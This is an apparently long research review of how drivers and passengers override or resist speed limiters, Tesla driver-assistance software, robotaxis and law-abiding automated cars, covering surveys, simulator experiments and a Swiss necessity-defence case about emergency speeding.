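GPS-based systems make other errors. New York's devices sometimes confused a highway with the slower service road beside it, or one level of a stacked road with another. City staff corrected the map by hand so that drivers could reach the right speed without the override button. Seven of the American fleets had similar problems, especially on ramps and around school zones and roadworks. Most could fix an error within 24 hours of a driver reporting it. This is quick enough to be useful to a fleet that uses the same roads every day, though the first driver to encounter the error still has to drive with the wrong limit or override it.

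Errors make some people less willing to use ISA. In one fleet, some drivers refused vehicles with the device after it applied wrong limits. Reagan (2024), a researcher at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, describes a milder response in *With the right mindset, speed-limiting technology can be liberating*. Inaccurate limits near home frustrated a colleague, who used the override button to get past them. A brief override can therefore keep a driver from abandoning the whole system.

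Errors are probably not the main reason private motorists switch ISA off. *Is technology ruining new cars*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on a survey of 1,584 UK car owners in January 2025. Nearly half of users turned speed assistance off at least some of the time, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*. GB News suggests that unreliability was a key factor, but Which? found that most people who switched it off felt they did not need it.

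Professional drivers also switch ISA off. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, it was the system they disabled second most often, after lane keeping, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Of the 20 ISA users whom Day and colleagues interviewed, six left it on all the time, 11 used it on particular journeys and three never used it.

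Someone who always drives with ISA off will not have to override it in an emergency. An occasional user may be worse prepared than either a regular user or someone who never uses it, because the car resists and the driver has had little practice overriding it. None of the trials tested this.

### Keeping to the limit in faster traffic

Merging and tailgating are problems mainly because other drivers speed. Waymo reported that drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix exceeded the speed limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on what the limit was. They were more than 5 mph over between 7% and 21% of the time. These figures come from more than a million speeds that the company's robotaxis recorded in May 2023. On every type of road in the study, some vehicles exceeded the limit by more than 25 mph. Waymo did not account for temporary limits in school and construction zones, so the true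 figures may be slightly higher.

A car that keeps exactly to the speed limit will often have a faster one behind it. Kerman described this as the biggest challenge for New York's drivers: "you're going the speed limit and nobody else is." The city made exceptions where traffic moved much faster than the posted limit, such as on the Brooklyn Bridge, so that its vehicles would not be much slower than the others.

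Reagan met the same problem on a 35-mile commute into the Washington area. Where the limit dropped from 65 to 55 mph, his car slowed well before the surrounding traffic did. On the way home, it held him at 55 until he reached the 65 mph sign, by which time other drivers had already sped up. He felt he was annoying them, so he moved to the middle or right lane and found the drive less stressful. Moving over requires another lane and no urgency, so it would be of little use to a driver on a single-lane ramp with a lorry close behind.

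The discomfort may ease as more cars have ISA. In a survey by Reagan's institute, more American drivers found a speed-limiting system acceptable when they imagined that 60–80% of other vehicles had one. Without that condition, 63.8% of the 1,802 respondents accepted a system that only warned them, 50% accepted a pedal that pushed back and 51.5% accepted a system that prevented them from accelerating past the limit. It is surprising that the last two figures are so close, because the British interviewees firmly insisted on an override. Most of the Americans had never driven with either system, so they may not have considered when they would need an override.

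### Volunteers, watched employees and rare emergencies

People who volunteer for an ISA trial are probably more willing than most to obey speed limits. Day and colleagues mention a study whose organisers had great difficulty finding volunteers even though they offered a 30% discount on car insurance. Drivers who objected strongly to losing control would have stayed away, and they may be the ones who would override the system most.

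Fleet employees have less choice, but they know that their employer is watching. New York tracks its vehicles live, and managers can change a device's settings remotely if a driver misuses the override, so an employee might hesitate to use it even for a good reason. In the study of American fleets, the researchers heard from managers, not drivers, and they acknowledge that those who agreed to take part may not be typical.

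Emergency journeys are also too rare to study in trials of this size. If a private motorist drives 10,000 miles a year and makes one emergency journey every 20 years, the 191,101 miles that New York's evaluators analysed after activating ISA would include about one such journey. The 2.9 million miles that the equipped vehicles had covered by October 2024 would include about 15. The real number was probably lower, because city employees seldom drive sick relatives while at work. To identify these journeys, the city would have to ask drivers why they pressed the button, because a 15-second override looks the same in the data whether the driver was merging, testing the device or taking someone to hospital.

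## Drivers' own accounts of losing control

New York City counted how often its drivers pressed an override button, but its evaluation did not include their reasons. Interviews can show why drivers take control, but not how often each reason arises. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) asked 103 Tesla drivers why they switched off their car's assistance and when it switched itself off. Many complained about slow, law-abiding driving, but their most frightening moments came when the car steered or braked for no apparent reason.

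### The drivers and their software

Every respondent reported having access to Autopilot, which worked mainly on highways, and 82% used Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which also drove on other roads. FSD Beta was an early version of what Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Autopilot and FSD Beta are both Level 2 systems.

The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, recruited drivers in the United States and Canada through Tesla forums and groups on sites such as Reddit and Facebook. Men made up 91% of the sample, the average age was 42, and 30% worked as engineers. People who join Tesla forums probably tolerate more faults than other owners and know the controls better. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain their complaints, but other owners may find it harder to take over.

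The software has changed since these drivers gave their accounts. One respondent doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without the driver stepping in, but a later version drove the heart attack patient in Georgia to hospital. Tesla has also added speed profiles such as "Mad Max". Some complaints about slowness and jerky steering may be out of date, but drivers' reasons for wanting control have probably changed less.

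### Taking over to save time

Some drivers switched the software off when they were in a hurry. One took over because the car was more cautious than they would have been. Another called FSD "great for obeying all the laws that it's supposed to" and drove by hand when running late. A third did not bother with it when rushing round the corner for a sandwich on a 15-minute lunch break.

Nordhoff and De Winter reported only categories that came up at least five times. They put hurrying in the same category as very short trips and awkward driveways, so the number of drivers who took over to save time is unknown.

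None of the published quotations describes an emergency journey, but a driver who takes over to save a few minutes at lunchtime would presumably do the same for a passenger with chest pain. The quoted drivers did not complain that the software had delayed the takeover. The main drawback of taking over is that the driver loses help with steering just when the passenger needs attention.

Other drivers wanted to go faster for safety. One said that they sometimes had to exceed the speed limit to get round another car safely, and had to switch Autopilot off to do so because "It only knows how to slow down." This resembles the fear that a speed limiter will trap a driver next to a hazard. The driver could still escape, but had to know in advance that the software would not speed up for them.

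Several drivers intervened without switching the software off, by pressing the accelerator to hurry the car through a junction or roundabout. One did this "more often than not" because FSD Beta was so slow at intersections that they would otherwise miss their turn and confuse other drivers.

Some people also used the software less when it obeyed traffic law more strictly. FSD Beta used to roll slowly through stop signs, as many American drivers do, until Tesla made it stop fully under pressure from NHTSA. One respondent then used the Beta less because the full stops held up traffic. A driver who takes over for this reason can roll through the sign by hand, so the software change may have prevented fewer rolling stops than it appears to. Nordhoff and De Winter could not tell whether switching the software off made crashes more or less likely.

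### Sudden braking and steering

One driver was on an interstate in clear weather when the car braked from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly, with other cars close behind. The driver did not use the software for about a month afterwards. Another had one hand on the wheel when FSD Beta swerved so hard that it pulled their arm off the armrest. They checked the video for a person or an animal and found nothing.

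A third driver took over when a head-on collision at 40 mph felt less than half a second away. The driver thought the car would probably have corrected itself, but did not want to risk it. Such cases make it hard to count the crashes that drivers prevented, because once a driver takes over, no one can observe what the software would have done.

All these drivers regained control. Drivers who failed to and were badly hurt would have been less likely to volunteer for an interview, so the sample probably understates how often drivers take over too late.

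Drivers also described the software handing back control without explanation. One was alone on the freeway when a red steering wheel appeared on the screen with an order to take over, and the car began to slow. A driver who had turned to help a passenger would find this harder to handle.

Passengers disliked these moments more than drivers did, and some drivers left the software off when family members were in the car. One said his wife had threatened to divorce him if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again. Nordhoff and De Winter attribute part of the passengers' discomfort to a perceived lack of control. A passenger feels the same swerve as the driver but cannot steer or brake to correct it.

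### Locked out for going too fast

When drivers went above a certain speed, the car flashed a warning and the software switched off. One driver remembered the cut-off as 80 mph, another as 82 and a third as 90. Drivers called the result "Autopilot jail" because they could not switch the software back on until they had stopped and parked.

Nordhoff and De Winter describe these drivers as having broken the speed limit. The speeds the drivers reported suggest that the relevant limit was a fixed cap set by Tesla, which a driver doing 80 mph would reach in either a 75 mph zone or a 55 mph zone. The drivers gave these speeds from memory and may have been using different versions of the software. The "Mad Max" profile can now reach 85 mph, so Tesla has apparently raised at least the lower caps.

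The lockout often happened mid-manoeuvre. One driver was accelerating past a truck, and another, using FSD Beta, wanted to go "just a little bit faster" to open a gap before changing lanes. Both would have had to finish without assistance while an alarm sounded. A driver who had learned to avoid the lockout switched the software off before speeding past other cars and back on afterwards, so the penalty led them to do the riskiest part of the drive unaided.

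Unlike a hard limit, a lockout leaves the driver full use of the accelerator and removes only the assistance. A healthy driver taking a passenger to hospital could continue at any speed. But for someone as ill as the driver in Georgia, losing the steering assistance could be far more dangerous than keeping to the speed limit.

### How researchers judged the drivers' control

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reassessed 99 of the interviews, leaving out four in German. To assess meaningful human control in practice, they judged whether the cars met drivers' and Tesla's expectations of safety, and whether the drivers understood their role, could step in and accepted responsibility.

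For the first part, they searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features and compared each description with Tesla's own. In more than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, the features worked as Tesla described and the driver felt safe. Emergency braking and collision warnings, which are meant for sudden hazards, were less consistent. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for a vehicle they had not noticed, but others reported false alarms or said the car would have hit debris.

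The drivers generally accepted responsibility, and one expected to "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot for a crash. But they were not always ready to take over. They were more alert with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, than with Autopilot on the highway. One driver looked at the scenery and felt less prepared to step in because Autopilot had rarely gone wrong. Drivers were often least ready to take over at high speed, when the car travels farthest during a second's delay.

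Suryana and colleagues concluded that Autopilot and FSD Beta "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. The drivers' uneven attention supports this, but the interviewers had not designed their questions to assess such control, and the researchers used their own judgement to classify each passage. Tesla had also chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so other drivers might have been less attentive.

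The verdict also does not cover urgency, because Suryana and colleagues considered only expectations about safety. They list saving time as a subject for future research. They would not have counted it as a failure if a car had refused to speed for a passenger with a blocked airway.

### Level 2 drivers who prefer to do it themselves

A second set of Delft interviews relied less on Tesla enthusiasts. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, used a recruitment agency to find 35 American drivers, 18 women and 17 men. All had spent more than six months driving cars that could control speed and steering together. The researchers asked the drivers when they switched these features off or avoided them.

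A sense of control was one of nine themes. One driver disliked "giving total control to the vehicle", even though Level 2 drivers can take over at any time. Another was uncomfortable letting the car make decisions for them. Others enjoyed driving or felt they did not need help. These drivers objected to handing over the task, and a better override button would not necessarily change that.

Respondents also linked control to blame. One said that if the robot makes a mistake, "it's your fault", and another preferred to keep their hands on the wheel because the law would hold them responsible for a death. Some would still have wanted control even if the car relieved them of legal responsibility. One said they could not imagine the weight on their conscience if the car struck a child while their hands were busy with something else.

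In this study too, a driver whose car was slow and careful by default said, "if I'm late for something, I'll take over and do it myself". Another believed they could get through heavy traffic faster than the software by using side roads. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios did not count how many people raised each theme, so the study doesn't show how common this is, but it does suggest that drivers outside Tesla forums also take over to save time.

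One respondent described driving through roadworks where cones directed traffic across the painted lines. The car followed the lane markings, which no longer applied, and tried to steer back into the marked lane. To stop it, the driver had to know to switch on the indicator, even though they were not turning.

### Surveys of imagined cars

The claim that people feel less control as automation rises comes mainly from surveys about hypothetical cars. For *Towards Autonomous Cars* (2014), Rödel, Stadler and colleagues surveyed 336 people online about cars at five levels of automation. Perceived control and fun fell continuously as the level rose, while acceptance was highest for the levels already on sale. Age, gender and experience with driver assistance also affected the ratings.

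Hewitt, Politis and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars*, found a similar decline among 187 Americans, nearly all of them licensed drivers. Each person read descriptions of six cars, one for each SAE level, and answered 26 questions about each. As automation rose, respondents generally expected to feel more anxious and less safe, and to have less control, although their ratings of the most automated cars were broadly positive.

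Hewitt and colleagues told respondents that the Level 5 car had no steering or speed controls, so its lower rating for control partly shows that people had read the description. Ratings also fell at the lower levels, although drivers of real Level 2 and Level 3 cars can take over whenever they want. The descriptions did not mention this and covered only cases in which the car required the driver to retake control, sometimes "with little or no warning". Respondents may have felt that they were losing control because nobody had told them they could take it back.

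The measure was imprecise. To compare their results with the 2014 survey, Hewitt and colleagues combined a question about having adequate control over the journey with one about having the knowledge to use the car, so a person who felt in control but was confused about how to use the car would have scored lower. Everyone also rated the cars in the same order, from least to most automated, which may have encouraged them to lower their ratings step by step.

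Respondents also rated how important their hands, feet and eyes would be in each car. The ratings changed fairly little from Level 0 to Level 4, then fell sharply at Level 5. Hewitt and colleagues infer that people recognise only two kinds of automation, partial and full. If this is right, many drivers would not know that a Level 3 car handles an override differently from a Level 2 car.

The surveys are good evidence of what people expect before they use a highly automated car, but weak evidence of how they feel after months of driving one. No comparable survey of Level 3 owners seems to exist, and there are fewer owners to survey as manufacturers withdraw these systems.

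### Drivers who feel safer with the software

People who had used Level 2 systems gave more mixed accounts. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, had already searched the Tesla interviews for passages in which drivers linked the car's behaviour to feeling safe or unsafe, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table counts passages, so one driver could be counted several times.

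| Task | Felt safe, and the car did what the driver wanted | Felt safe, although it did not | Felt unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 21 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 | 0 | 3 |

Drivers felt safe in 54 of these passages and unsafe in 37. In 13 of the 54, they felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted. Two drivers explained that they could correct its braking at once. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and said this was why they felt "very safe". The other pressed the brake whenever the car was slow to stop, and had never felt unsafe.

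These two drivers felt in control because of a quick override as well as the software's performance. Their accounts support designs that keep the pedals available, but don't prove that the drivers would react in time. In their later paper, Suryana and colleagues cite a finding that 78% of drivers were unable to override unnecessary braking, but they don't explain how that study measured this.

Other drivers felt they had gained control because the car did the tedious work. One felt safer when Autopilot kept the car in its lane, since they could look further ahead for threats. A second checked all the mirrors more often than when driving by hand. A third, who is blind on the right side, found the display of nearby vehicles helpful when changing lanes. This driver doubted they could get through Atlanta's wide interstate without Autopilot.

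These are beliefs about attention rather than measurements, and other respondents admitted that they watched the road less. Drivers who are used to automated steering may also find it harder to drive by hand in an emergency. One driver, who praised the lane keeping, said that switching it off was like "starting out driving again". If a passenger fell ill, this driver might have to take over and speed while feeling out of practice.

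### Robotaxi passengers

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had ridden in robotaxis in Chinese cities within the previous six months. Most had used Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Some had taken a single ride and one had taken more than 100. The researchers also took 22 rides. All the interviewees were between 19 and 29 and found the study through social media advertisements or other participants, so the study provides little evidence about older or more reluctant passengers.

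Some of these robotaxi passengers reported a greater sense of agency, which included feeling in control of the ride and feeling free in a car they had to themselves. This would be surprising if perceived control simply fell with each level of automation, but they were probably comparing the robotaxi with an ordinary taxi. Unlike a driver who hands over the wheel, a taxi passenger has no control of the driving to lose, and gains a private space without a stranger in the front seat.

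Some robotaxi passengers were anxious about having less control, or doubted that the software's designers had enough experience of real driving. They were also uncomfortable leaving life-and-death decisions to the car. Others thought robotaxis were safer than human drivers because the cars were cautious, obeyed the law and could not get into an argument with them. However, over-cautious driving was also among the main complaints.

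Deng and He also found that passengers were unsure what to do in an emergency, partly because the companies had given them too little instruction and support. This uncertainty does no harm on an ordinary ride, but if someone falls ill, the passenger has to find out what the car will allow while looking after them. In a taxi with a human driver, the passenger can explain what has happened, and the driver may agree to hurry.

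Passengers wanted better emergency support and more ways to adjust how the car drove. Earlier researchers had reached similar conclusions from staged rides, in which a hidden person controlled a supposedly driverless car. Deng and He cite two of these tests. In one, nine participants wanted an easy way out of the car in an emergency. In the other, the researchers proposed an emergency stop and a speed control for passengers. Waymo's pull-over button partly meets the request for emergency support.

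## Experiments on conflict between users and law-abiding cars

Drivers' accounts of taking over to save time come from different trips in different traffic, whereas an experimenter can put everyone on the same trip, have the car obey a rule they would rather it broke, and record what they do. In the most direct test so far, people asked a car to stop in a no-stopping zone, but nobody was ill or in danger. Other researchers have studied who gets blamed when a car breaks a rule, what happens when the driver and the software steer in different directions, and what passengers want in a driverless taxi.

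### Breaking a rule and wanting the car to break it

In *Law and order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) showed 49 German drivers three short videos of an automated car obeying the law. In the first, the car kept to a 60 km/h limit while others overtook it. In the second, it drove past a friend standing in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on. In the third, it kept the legal distance from the car in front, and other drivers kept cutting into the gap.

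| Situation | Would break the rule if driving by hand | Wanted the car to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a friend in a no-stopping zone | 35 of 49 | 16 of 49 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 31 of 49 | 9 of 49 |
| Keeping the legal distance | 29 of 49 | 9 of 49 |

At least half the respondents said they would want to take over in each situation, and about three-quarters said so for the parking situation. More people wanted to take over than wanted the car to behave differently. Stampf and colleagues infer that people want to keep the responsibility for breaking rules rather than have the car do it.

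This is plausible, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked how the car *should* behave and how respondents *would* behave. Many drivers who speed would agree that they shouldn't, so some of the answers may reflect the difference between people's ideals and their habits. The researchers also did not ask respondents who wanted to take over what they would do next.

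The preference for a law-abiding car may also depend on trust. Stampf and colleagues cite a study in which people who distrusted automated cars wanted them to go slower than they would drive themselves, while people with high trust wanted roughly their own driving speed. If so, passengers may object more to strict obedience as they get used to the cars.

### Three ways to answer an unlawful request

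A car that accepts spoken requests will sooner or later get an unlawful one. Stampf and colleagues identified three ways to handle it:

- The car hands over both control and responsibility, and the person has to drive.
- The car keeps driving but asks the person to accept responsibility, then does what they asked.
- The car keeps both control and responsibility, and refuses.

They tested all three in virtual reality with 30 people aged 18 to 34, most of whom considered themselves moderately law-abiding. Each participant had to pick up a man on the way to work. He stood in a no-stopping zone on a city street, with a legal parking area further along. Participants who drove on to the parking area waited about a minute for him to walk there.

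In the automated drives, the pedals did not work and the steering wheel was retracted. Participants spoke to the car, and a researcher pressed keys to make it respond. When someone asked it to stop illegally, the car warned them about the no-stopping zone. It then either offered them the controls, asked "Should I stop here anyway?", or announced that it would find a nearby place to stop. For comparison, participants also drove manually, with and without a spoken warning as they slowed to stop.

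Everyone completed each version twice, once with two other cars parked illegally nearby. The other cars made no significant difference to behaviour, conflict or trust, so the table combines the two drives.

| Version | Illegal stops | Conflict (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 52 of 60 | 1.80 | 3.44 |
| Driving by hand, with a warning | 47 of 60 | 3.24 | 3.49 |
| Car hands over control and responsibility | 41 of 60 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
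| Car asks the user to accept responsibility | 46 of 60 | 3.32 | 3.79 |
| Car refuses | 0 of 60 | 3.29 | 3.87 |

In the 120 drives where the automated car left the choice to them, participants stopped illegally nearly three-quarters of the time. When the car asked them to confirm an unlawful request, they withdrew it in only six drives, even though stopping legally would have delayed them by only a minute. Asking for confirmation therefore did little to filter out requests made for trivial reasons. It might do more on a real road, where the driver could be fined €20 or €35.

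More surprisingly, participants reported about as much conflict with a car that did what they asked as with one that refused, and the analysis gave strong evidence that the version of the car made no difference to the conflict score. Even a warning to someone driving by hand raised the score almost as much as a refusal.

The questionnaire probably explains this. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The system prefers a different outcome than I do in this situation." That becomes true as soon as the car mentions the law, even if it then does what the user wants. The scores therefore measure disagreement better than frustration. Stampf and colleagues add that participants could complete the task even when the car refused, and they suggest testing a car that refuses without offering an alternative. That would be closer to an emergency, because a passenger with a blocked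 airway has no alternative comparable to the parking area.

The refusing car had the highest overall trust score, but the differences between the three automated versions were not statistically significant. About four-fifths of its lead over driving by hand came from one of the six items, the item on whether the vehicle performed well enough for the person to do something else, such as read. The refusing car averaged 3.50 on this item and driving by hand averaged 1.38. On the direct question about trust, the refusing car had the lowest average of the five versions, though again the difference was not significant.

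In their comments, sixteen participants said that being questioned or refused had little or no effect on their trust, seven said it increased their trust and four said it reduced their trust. One of the four complained, "I cannot stop even if I say it explicitly". Another participant trusted the car more because it had assessed the situation correctly, but still felt "somewhat powerless".

Stampf and colleagues conclude that cars should preferably refuse unlawful requests, since refusal prevents violations and did not increase conflict or reduce trust. This is sensible for parking but does not extend to an emergency journey, where the consequences of refusal for the patient could be far worse than a minute's wait. A passenger looking after someone ill might do best with a car that asks for confirmation, because it would speed up once they confirmed, without making them drive. But the experiment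 suggests that many people with no emergency would also confirm.

### Blame for breaking a rule and for keeping it

A company that lets its cars break rules will be held accountable when this goes wrong. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues ran three online experiments on how people in the UK would judge such cases. Each participant read nine illustrated stories in which a vehicle met an obstacle, such as a deer, a fallen bin or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Some participants were told that a Level 5 system was driving, and others that a professional driver was. Both had "an impeccable safety record".

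In the first experiment, with 129 people, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which is legal when safe. In the second, with 152 people, it crossed double solid lines, which the researchers presented as illegal. In both, an unforeseeable event, such as a car reversing out of a driveway, led to either a collision with minor injuries or a near miss. In the third, with 171 people, the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked or waited. The stories also described what would have happened if the vehicle had done the opposite.

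| What the vehicle did | Average blame after a bad outcome (0 to 10) | Average blame after a good outcome or near miss | Software compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line legally | 3.92 | 2.15 | Blamed more in urgent situations only |
| Crossed the line illegally | 5.49 | 2.90 | Blamed more |
| Stayed in its lane | 3.54 | 1.52 | Blamed more |

The outcome affected blame more than whether the driver was software or a human. A vehicle that broke the law and narrowly avoided a crash received less blame than one that obeyed the law and hit something. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the difference in outcome was due to luck.

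Participants blamed the software more than the human driver, both for crossing the line illegally and for staying in the lane. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the extra blame just by programming its cars to obey every rule. But the extra blame was modest. For an illegal crossing, blame averaged 4.54 for software and 3.86 for human drivers.

The gap in trust was wider. After an illegal crossing, participants rated their trust in the human driver at 6.17 out of 10 and in the software at 3.94. Part of this gap probably existed before the experiment, since people who already distrusted automated cars also gave the software in the stories lower ratings.

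Participants blamed a vehicle less for a near miss if it had been reacting to an urgent hazard. After a collision, urgency made no significant difference to blame for an illegal crossing, and it increased blame for a legal one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect software to react quickly and precisely, and judge it harshly when it fails in a situation that requires such reactions.

"Urgent" here means that something was about to happen within seconds. The researchers grouped the stories by the pattern of blame they attracted, and the story about making way for an ambulance was in the less urgent group, along with the one about overtaking a cyclist. None of the nine stories involved speeding to hospital. The results are relevant to sudden hazards, but only indirectly relevant to emergency journeys, where other road users cannot see the reason for breaking a rule.

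The experiments also do not show whether people want cars to break rules, and nobody asked the participants directly what the car should have done. After a bad outcome, participants assigned less blame for staying in lane than for crossing illegally, which might suggest that people prefer a car to do nothing. But some of the bad outcomes in the third experiment were only traffic jams, while those in the second were all collisions.

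On average, people were also less willing to use an automated car after reading stories in which its illegal crossing led to a collision. In the third experiment, willingness fell too after stories in which the car obeyed the law and the outcome was bad. Near misses after an illegal crossing had no significant effect.

Each story had a single operator, so the experiments do not cover a driver who could have overridden the software but did not. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Awad and colleagues, which found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. This suggests that a Level 2 driver who fails to correct the car may take most of the blame, as some of the Tesla drivers expected.

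### When the driver and the software steer different ways

In a sudden hazard, a conflict between driver and software may have to be resolved in about a second, and UNECE's Level 3 rules sometimes give the software priority. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the software has more or less power to prevail over the driver.

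Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered their lane about a second ahead, and the software steered left to avoid it. Neither the driver nor the software could brake.

The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. One group's steering had no effect during the manoeuvre. The other two groups could push against the motor that turned the wheel, and the motor was about three times as strong for one of these groups as for the other. Each driver met eight obstacles that the software tried to avoid, followed by one failure. In half the failures, the software did nothing about a real obstacle, and in the rest it steered into oncoming traffic when the lane ahead was clear.

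| Who could steer | Collisions when the software worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it swerved wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Driver and strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Driver and weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the software was right, drivers who could easily overpower it hit 23% of the obstacles, probably because they resisted the wheel or held it too firmly. When it swerved wrongly, being able to overpower it saved five of the eight drivers. Both differences between the strong and weak motors were statistically significant.

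Drivers could in principle overpower the strong motor, but only one in eight avoided a collision when it steered the car into oncoming traffic. When a disagreement lasts only a second, an override that the driver cannot use in time is little better than having none.

Which design is safer depends on how often the software is wrong. On these figures, the weak motor would lead to fewer collisions only if the software made more than about one wrong swerve for every three correct ones. Software could be wrong that often because pedestrians rarely appear one second ahead, while software that monitors every mile has many chances to react to something that is not there. The threshold is very rough, because only eight drivers in each group experienced each kind of failure.

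The failures in which the software did nothing may show a different problem, that drivers had learned to wait for it. All the drivers steered by hand between interventions, so those in the software-only group could still have avoided the obstacle, but six of eight hit it. However, the researchers had told everyone that the software would always help, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

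Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Handing Over the Keys*, studied how drivers feel when a car takes control. Twelve drivers in Cork sat in a Volkswagen Polo surrounded by screens and completed two simulated drives of about 12 minutes. In one drive, the car took control nine times, each time as a hazard appeared. At each takeover, a tone sounded, and the steering wheel and pedals stopped working for 5 to 30 seconds while the car avoided the accident.

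Most of the drivers disliked it when the car took control. They described this as "scary" and often could not tell why the car had intervened. Some doubted themselves afterwards, and one imagined wondering, "should I be driving?" But most also accepted that the car could take over when they had reacted too slowly, and one was relieved when it saved a pedestrian. Several would have preferred the car to add to their own braking or steering instead of replacing it.

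The set-up may have made the drivers more resentful. The researchers told them that the car might not take over at all if they drove well enough, but it took over at the same points regardless, so even a careful driver had reason to feel criticised. Drivers who insisted that an intervention was unnecessary may sometimes have been right. Their annoyance is still relevant to a car that resists a driver in an emergency, because that driver would also believe they had a good reason for their actions.

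Taking back control can also be dangerous, even when the driver does it quickly. Loughborough University's *Researchers use virtual reality to understand how people respond when self-driving taxis* describes a separate simulator study in which 87 people watched videos, read or ate before the car prompted them to resume driving. Very few checked their mirrors before taking control, and some kept watching a film after they had started to drive.

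### Passengers in a virtual taxi

A robotaxi passenger cannot override the car by taking the wheel. The British Department for Transport's report *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform* (2025) describes how 81 adults and 10 children reacted to emergencies in a virtual self-driving taxi. The researchers, from Loughborough University and the company Lacuna Agency, deliberately recruited people whom transport studies often overlook, including many with disabilities.

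Each person experienced three of six scenarios, alone or with three others. Each scenario lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and the researchers repeated it to give people time to respond. A moderator, also in the virtual world, asked what they would do and what they would need from the taxi.

In the medical scenario, a stranger lay on the floor of the taxi and said, "I don't feel well". Participants considered finding out what was wrong, giving basic first aid, calling the emergency services and redirecting the taxi to a hospital. Some just wanted to get out. Some men worried that others might accuse them of inappropriate behaviour if they moved the person. The researchers suggested that cameras in the taxi could reassure them.

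The Department for Transport does not mention asking the taxi to go faster among the actions it describes for this scenario. People may have thought first about getting help and choosing a destination. But they were dealing with a virtual stranger with vague symptoms, and might have cared more about speed if their own child had stopped breathing.

Passengers in this scenario may also want opposite things, a problem that a private driver seldom faces. One may want to stop and get out while another needs to reach hospital. An emergency stop button, one of the features participants most wanted, would help the first passenger but delay the second.

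A conflict with traffic law is clearer in the scenario where a pedestrian tried to open the door while the taxi waited at a red light. Some participants would have locked the doors and called an operator, and others wanted to leave by the opposite door. Another option was to tell the taxi to drive away, which would have meant running the red light. The department discusses this option as a matter of accessible controls, such as voice commands, and not as a request to break the law.

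The study is useful evidence of what a varied group of people would want, including needs engineers might overlook. For instance, a blind passenger might not know that someone was trying the door. The study is weaker evidence that the proposed controls would work, because participants described features they could not try.

### Rehearsed emergencies and real ones

The German and Irish studies both found that people may accept a law-abiding or protective car in principle but still want to make the final decision themselves. One Cork driver thought "everyone should have it, just not me". The steering experiment shows that giving drivers the final decision can cause or prevent collisions, depending on whether the driver or the software is right.

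None of these experiments shows how often people would override a car in a real emergency, and it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the rate. Participants risked no fine, injury or prosecution, which may have made them readier to break rules, but they also had nobody to save, which removed the strongest reason to break them. Professor Gary Burnett of Loughborough University said that virtual reality captured "authentic emotional and behavioural responses". It may do so better than a questionnaire, but people who have just heard a safety briefing and know they can take off the headset are unlikely to feel the same fear as someone with a dying relative.

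Two of the experiments also gave drivers practice that few would get on a real road. The Cork drivers lost control nine times in 12 minutes, and the drivers in the steering experiment met eight obstacles in a two-hour session. The participants in the German virtual reality study and the steering experiment were all under 35, whereas the people most likely to have a heart attack or stroke in a car are older.

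Researchers could narrow the gap in evidence safely by using a driving simulator. Participants could be asked to get an ill relative to a hospital in a virtual car that either hands over control, asks for confirmation or prevents speeding. Researchers could time how long participants took to find the override, and record whether they also ran red lights or gave up and called an ambulance.

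## Legal and ethical arguments about breaking a rule in an emergency

Participants in those experiments did not risk a fine, but a driver who speeds to a hospital in an emergency may have to justify it in court. Many legal systems have a necessity defence, which can clear someone who broke a law to prevent a greater harm. Courts have accepted it for speeding, usually on strict conditions. They decide whether those conditions were met after the event, when they have time to examine the evidence, whereas a hard limit on the vehicle's speed prevents the driver from speeding at all, whatever the reason.

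### Drivers who pleaded necessity

In Switzerland, the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2022), a cantonal appeal court, acquitted a man caught by a speed camera driving at 200 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. His wife had heart disease and had forgotten to take her tablets. During the drive she felt pressure in her chest, had a coughing fit and struggled to breathe. He was rushing her home to her medicine rather than to a hospital. Prosecutors had asked for a suspended prison sentence of 12 months and a fine.

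The driver had to satisfy four conditions:

- Someone was in immediate danger.
- There was no other way to avert it.
- He was protecting a more important interest than the one he harmed.
- He kept the risk to others as low as the emergency allowed.

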